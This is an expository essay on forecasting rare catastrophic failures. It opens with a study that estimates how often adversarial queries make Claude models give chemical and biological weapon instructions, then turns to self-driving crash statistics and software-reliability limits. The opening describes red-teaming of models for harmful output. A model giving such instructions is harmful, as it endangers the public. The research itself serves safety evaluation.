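*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk for a service that receives millions of different prompts, which the probability for one prompt doesn't give. It does this by extrapolation, without a proposal distribution. For each prompt in a test set, the researchers measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific text, they can compute its probability in one pass through the model, even when the model would almost never write it.

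They then fit a trend to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They assume that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that 1 query in n exceeds. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same proportion. For example, if 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 1 query in 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 4 in 10,000, for 1 in 100,000.

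This extrapolation assumes that the tail follows the Gumbel form from extreme value theory and that the ten highest results already belong to that tail. It also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. People trying to misuse a model may change their queries when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues did not study such changes.

The tests used Anthropic's Claude models and queries that another model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. If the 72%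 and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were more accurate when the researchers measured elicitation probabilities by sampling up to 500 answers per query and checking for a keyword. The average error in this test was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test covered much more common behaviour. The researchers also used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance that at least one query in a large set would produce a specific harmful text, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the text.

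The largest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, and Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions. A longer extrapolation depends more on the trend continuing, and a separate cause of failure can break the trend. If 1 query in 50,000 reliably produced a harmful answer for an unrelated reason, a test set of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of containing none of them, and the fitted line would then be the same as if they did not exist.

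## Records of self-driving fleets

Self-driving taxis are the clearest public case of estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe from an agent's real experience. US regulators require their operators to report crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rates. These records are on-policy logs, since the taxis drive under the policy being judged, and all the limits on counting described earlier apply to them.

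### The miles needed to bound the death rate

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is an independent trial, the exact form of the rule of three gives, for 95% confidence,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

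Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is no deadlier than human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is a minimum, because it allows no deaths, and a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

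Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test driving before release. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo (2026) published its latest figures on 24 September. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. Those miles don't refute the conclusion, since most of them come from a taxi service already open to the public.

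### Injuries and serious injuries

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages imply the counts below. The Poisson intervals are for Waymo's count and treat the human rate as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
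| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Three crashes are too few to measure the rate of serious crashes precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about a hundredth to a seventh of the human rate. But three crashes are enough to establish that the rate is lower than the human one, because showing that a large difference exists takes far fewer events than measuring its size.

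The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes over 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (interval 87% to 99%).

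Minor crashes are plentiful but harder to compare with those of human drivers. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report small collisions. To correct for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 crash reports from several operators for *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the crashes to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate for the remaining crashes was 68% below the human rate, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The interval allows for chance in the count but not for misjudgements in reading the reports.

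### Deaths

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone. Its count of serious crashes could include at most about three fatal ones, apart from any crashes whose severity was still unknown. There was probably at least one, since in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

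The human rate depends on what is counted. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is twice Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because theirs counts deaths, and a two-car crash that kills one person is one death but two involvements. Waymo counts its crashes by vehicle, so involvements are the fairer comparison. At the human rate of involvement, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

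| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

One fatal crash would therefore be good evidence that the cars are less deadly than human drivers, but three would not. The conclusion can depend on how analysts classify a single crash. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a death in Dallas that August, in which another car threw a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The death happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas in the comparison. A count of all fatal crashes involving self-driving cars would include one like this, but a count of only those the cars helped to cause might not.

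### One record, many policies

The calculations treat the 271.3 million miles as trials of one agent in one environment, but Waymo pools miles from all its software releases. It argues, correctly, that recent driving makes up most of the total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring such fleets, puts the mileage at 170.7 million in December 2025, which implies that at least a third of the record dates from the first half of 2026.

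A new release still starts with little evidence of its own. In four weeks, the fleet drives about 15 million miles. At Waymo's usual rates, it would be expected to have about 10 injury crashes but only 0.17 serious ones over that distance. If an update doubled both rates, the increase to 20 injury crashes would be noticeable, but there would still be a 72% chance of no serious crash. The long record is evidence of the new release's safety only to the extent that the release behaves like its predecessors.

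The places where a fleet drives also change. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta in its June update. Human drivers' injury-crash rate in Waymo's comparison ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a shift in mileage between cities can change the overall rate even if the driving stays the same. Waymo adjusts the human rate for where its cars drive, but no adjustment can account for conditions missing from the data. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

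### Disputes about the human rate

Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. They used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo adds an estimate of injury crashes unreported to the police and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's figures show its cars having 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues' figures show 76% fewer.

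Across all cities, however, the two comparisons find nearly the same reduction, 82% and 81%. Waymo uses a human crash rate about two and a half times the one Teoh and colleagues use, but it also counts more of its own injury crashes per mile, by about the same factor, because Teoh and colleagues left out those they judged too minor to report. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's comparison would show a reduction of about 74%. The dispute therefore casts more doubt on the size of Waymo's advantage than on whether it has one.

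Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers, because they have nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 81% of crashes with an empty Waymo caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. But this can't explain most of the improvement, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's deployed 95% less often than expected from the human rate.

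The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Insurance data allow a stricter comparison, with drivers of recent cars that have modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over 25.3 million miles, injury claims against Waymo were 90% below those for this group and 92% below those for all drivers.

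### Operators choose which records exist

Waymo decides where its cars drive and voluntarily publishes their mileage. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which lets it cover every operator that files federal reports. The mix can show that a fleet has relatively few intersection crashes, but not how often the fleet crashes, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

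Serious crashes also affect which fleets remain on the road. Teoh and colleagues note that two of them ended driverless programmes: Uber's, after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's, after a car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Waymo therefore has the longest record partly because it has not had such a crash. Its figures still describe its own fleet, but they are a poor guide to the risk from a new company's fleet.

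### Predicting rare crashes from common ones

Because deaths are rare, forecasters can instead count more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses or minor injuries, and multiply their rate by the chance that such an event turns into a catastrophe. Splitting also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it measures all of them on the agent being tested, while road-safety forecasts often take the last one from data on human drivers.

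Waymo's record can be used to test the assumption that injury crashes are serious as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers. Among human drivers' injury crashes, about 1 in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only 3 were. The chance of 3 or fewer at that rate is less than 1%.

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected at the human rate. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, and a Waymo hit another vehicle from behind in only 2. Rear-end crashes are probably less likely to cause serious injuries than the intersection crashes that Waymo mostly avoids. Using the human ratio made Waymo look too dangerous here, but it would make a fleet that was good at avoiding minor bumps and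 bad at noticing pedestrians look too safe.

Hard braking is even more difficult to interpret as a warning sign, because a software release that brakes more firmly for pedestrians would produce more hard braking and fewer deaths.

Extreme-value theory tries to estimate the last factor from the near misses themselves. Let r be the frequency of encounters closer than some threshold, d the further distance from that threshold to a collision, σ the typical amount by which encounters pass the threshold, and ξ a parameter for the shape of the tail. For a high enough threshold, under fairly general conditions, the crash probability is approximately

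r × (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes r × exp(−d/σ) when ξ is zero. If ξ is negative, the tail has an end, and the predicted probability is zero for any collision beyond it.

Suppose one trip in 1,000 includes an encounter in which the car comes within a second of a collision, and σ is 0.1 seconds. The forecast depends heavily on ξ:

| Tail shape ξ | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1 million trips |
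| 0 | 1 in 22 million trips |
| −0.05 | 1 in 1 billion trips |
| −0.1 | none |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could not reliably distinguish between any neighbouring rows. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 10,000 near misses. The formula also assumes that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses, but a car that never detects a pedestrian may hit one without having had any similar near misses.

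Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tested such forecasts in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*. They observed how closely vehicles missed each other at twelve junctions with traffic lights, used this to estimate the number of right-angle crashes, and compared the estimates with crash records. At seven junctions, the estimate fell within the range that the recorded crashes supported. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts. These results are encouraging for comparing junctions, but the records were of past crashes, so the study did not test a true forecast. It also did not involve deaths, or a driver whose behaviour changes with each software release.

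### The limits of testing

Software engineers debated this problem long before driverless taxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft systems that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this standard takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one copy running continuously.

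The human death rate on the road is much easier to test against than the aircraft limit. At 25 miles per hour, it is about 1 death in 4 million hours, or around 270 times that limit. A large taxi fleet can therefore accumulate enough hours to test it, but an aircraft developer could not accumulate enough to test the aircraft limit before certification.

Butler and Finelli also argued that backup systems don't avoid the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But if 1 failure in 1,000 affects both, they fail together once in 100 million hours. Showing that shared failures are rarer than this would take about as much testing as the original problem requires.

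*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how limited a failure-free record is as a basis for prediction. If an assessor starts with a uniform prior over the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

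One reply is that assessors know more than a uniform prior reflects. Under the conservative Bayesian formula given earlier, someone already 90% sure that a fleet was ten times less deadly than human drivers would need about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than they are. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that evidence from design and past products can help, but doubted that it could justify the extreme confidence that aircraft software requires. The road example has a similar weakness, because the assessor needs evidence to justify being 90% sure in the first place. Simulated driving tests can provide some of that evidence if the simulator is realistic.

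Another reply is to stop requiring proof of safety before release. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalise the practice of starting with limited use and expanding as the safe record grows. At the start, the operator needs confidence only that the next small stage will probably pass without an accident, which takes much less evidence than showing a very low accident rate over a vehicle's lifetime. Driverless taxi services have grown in roughly this way. But passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and with each software update or new city, it is uncertain how much of the earlier record still applies.
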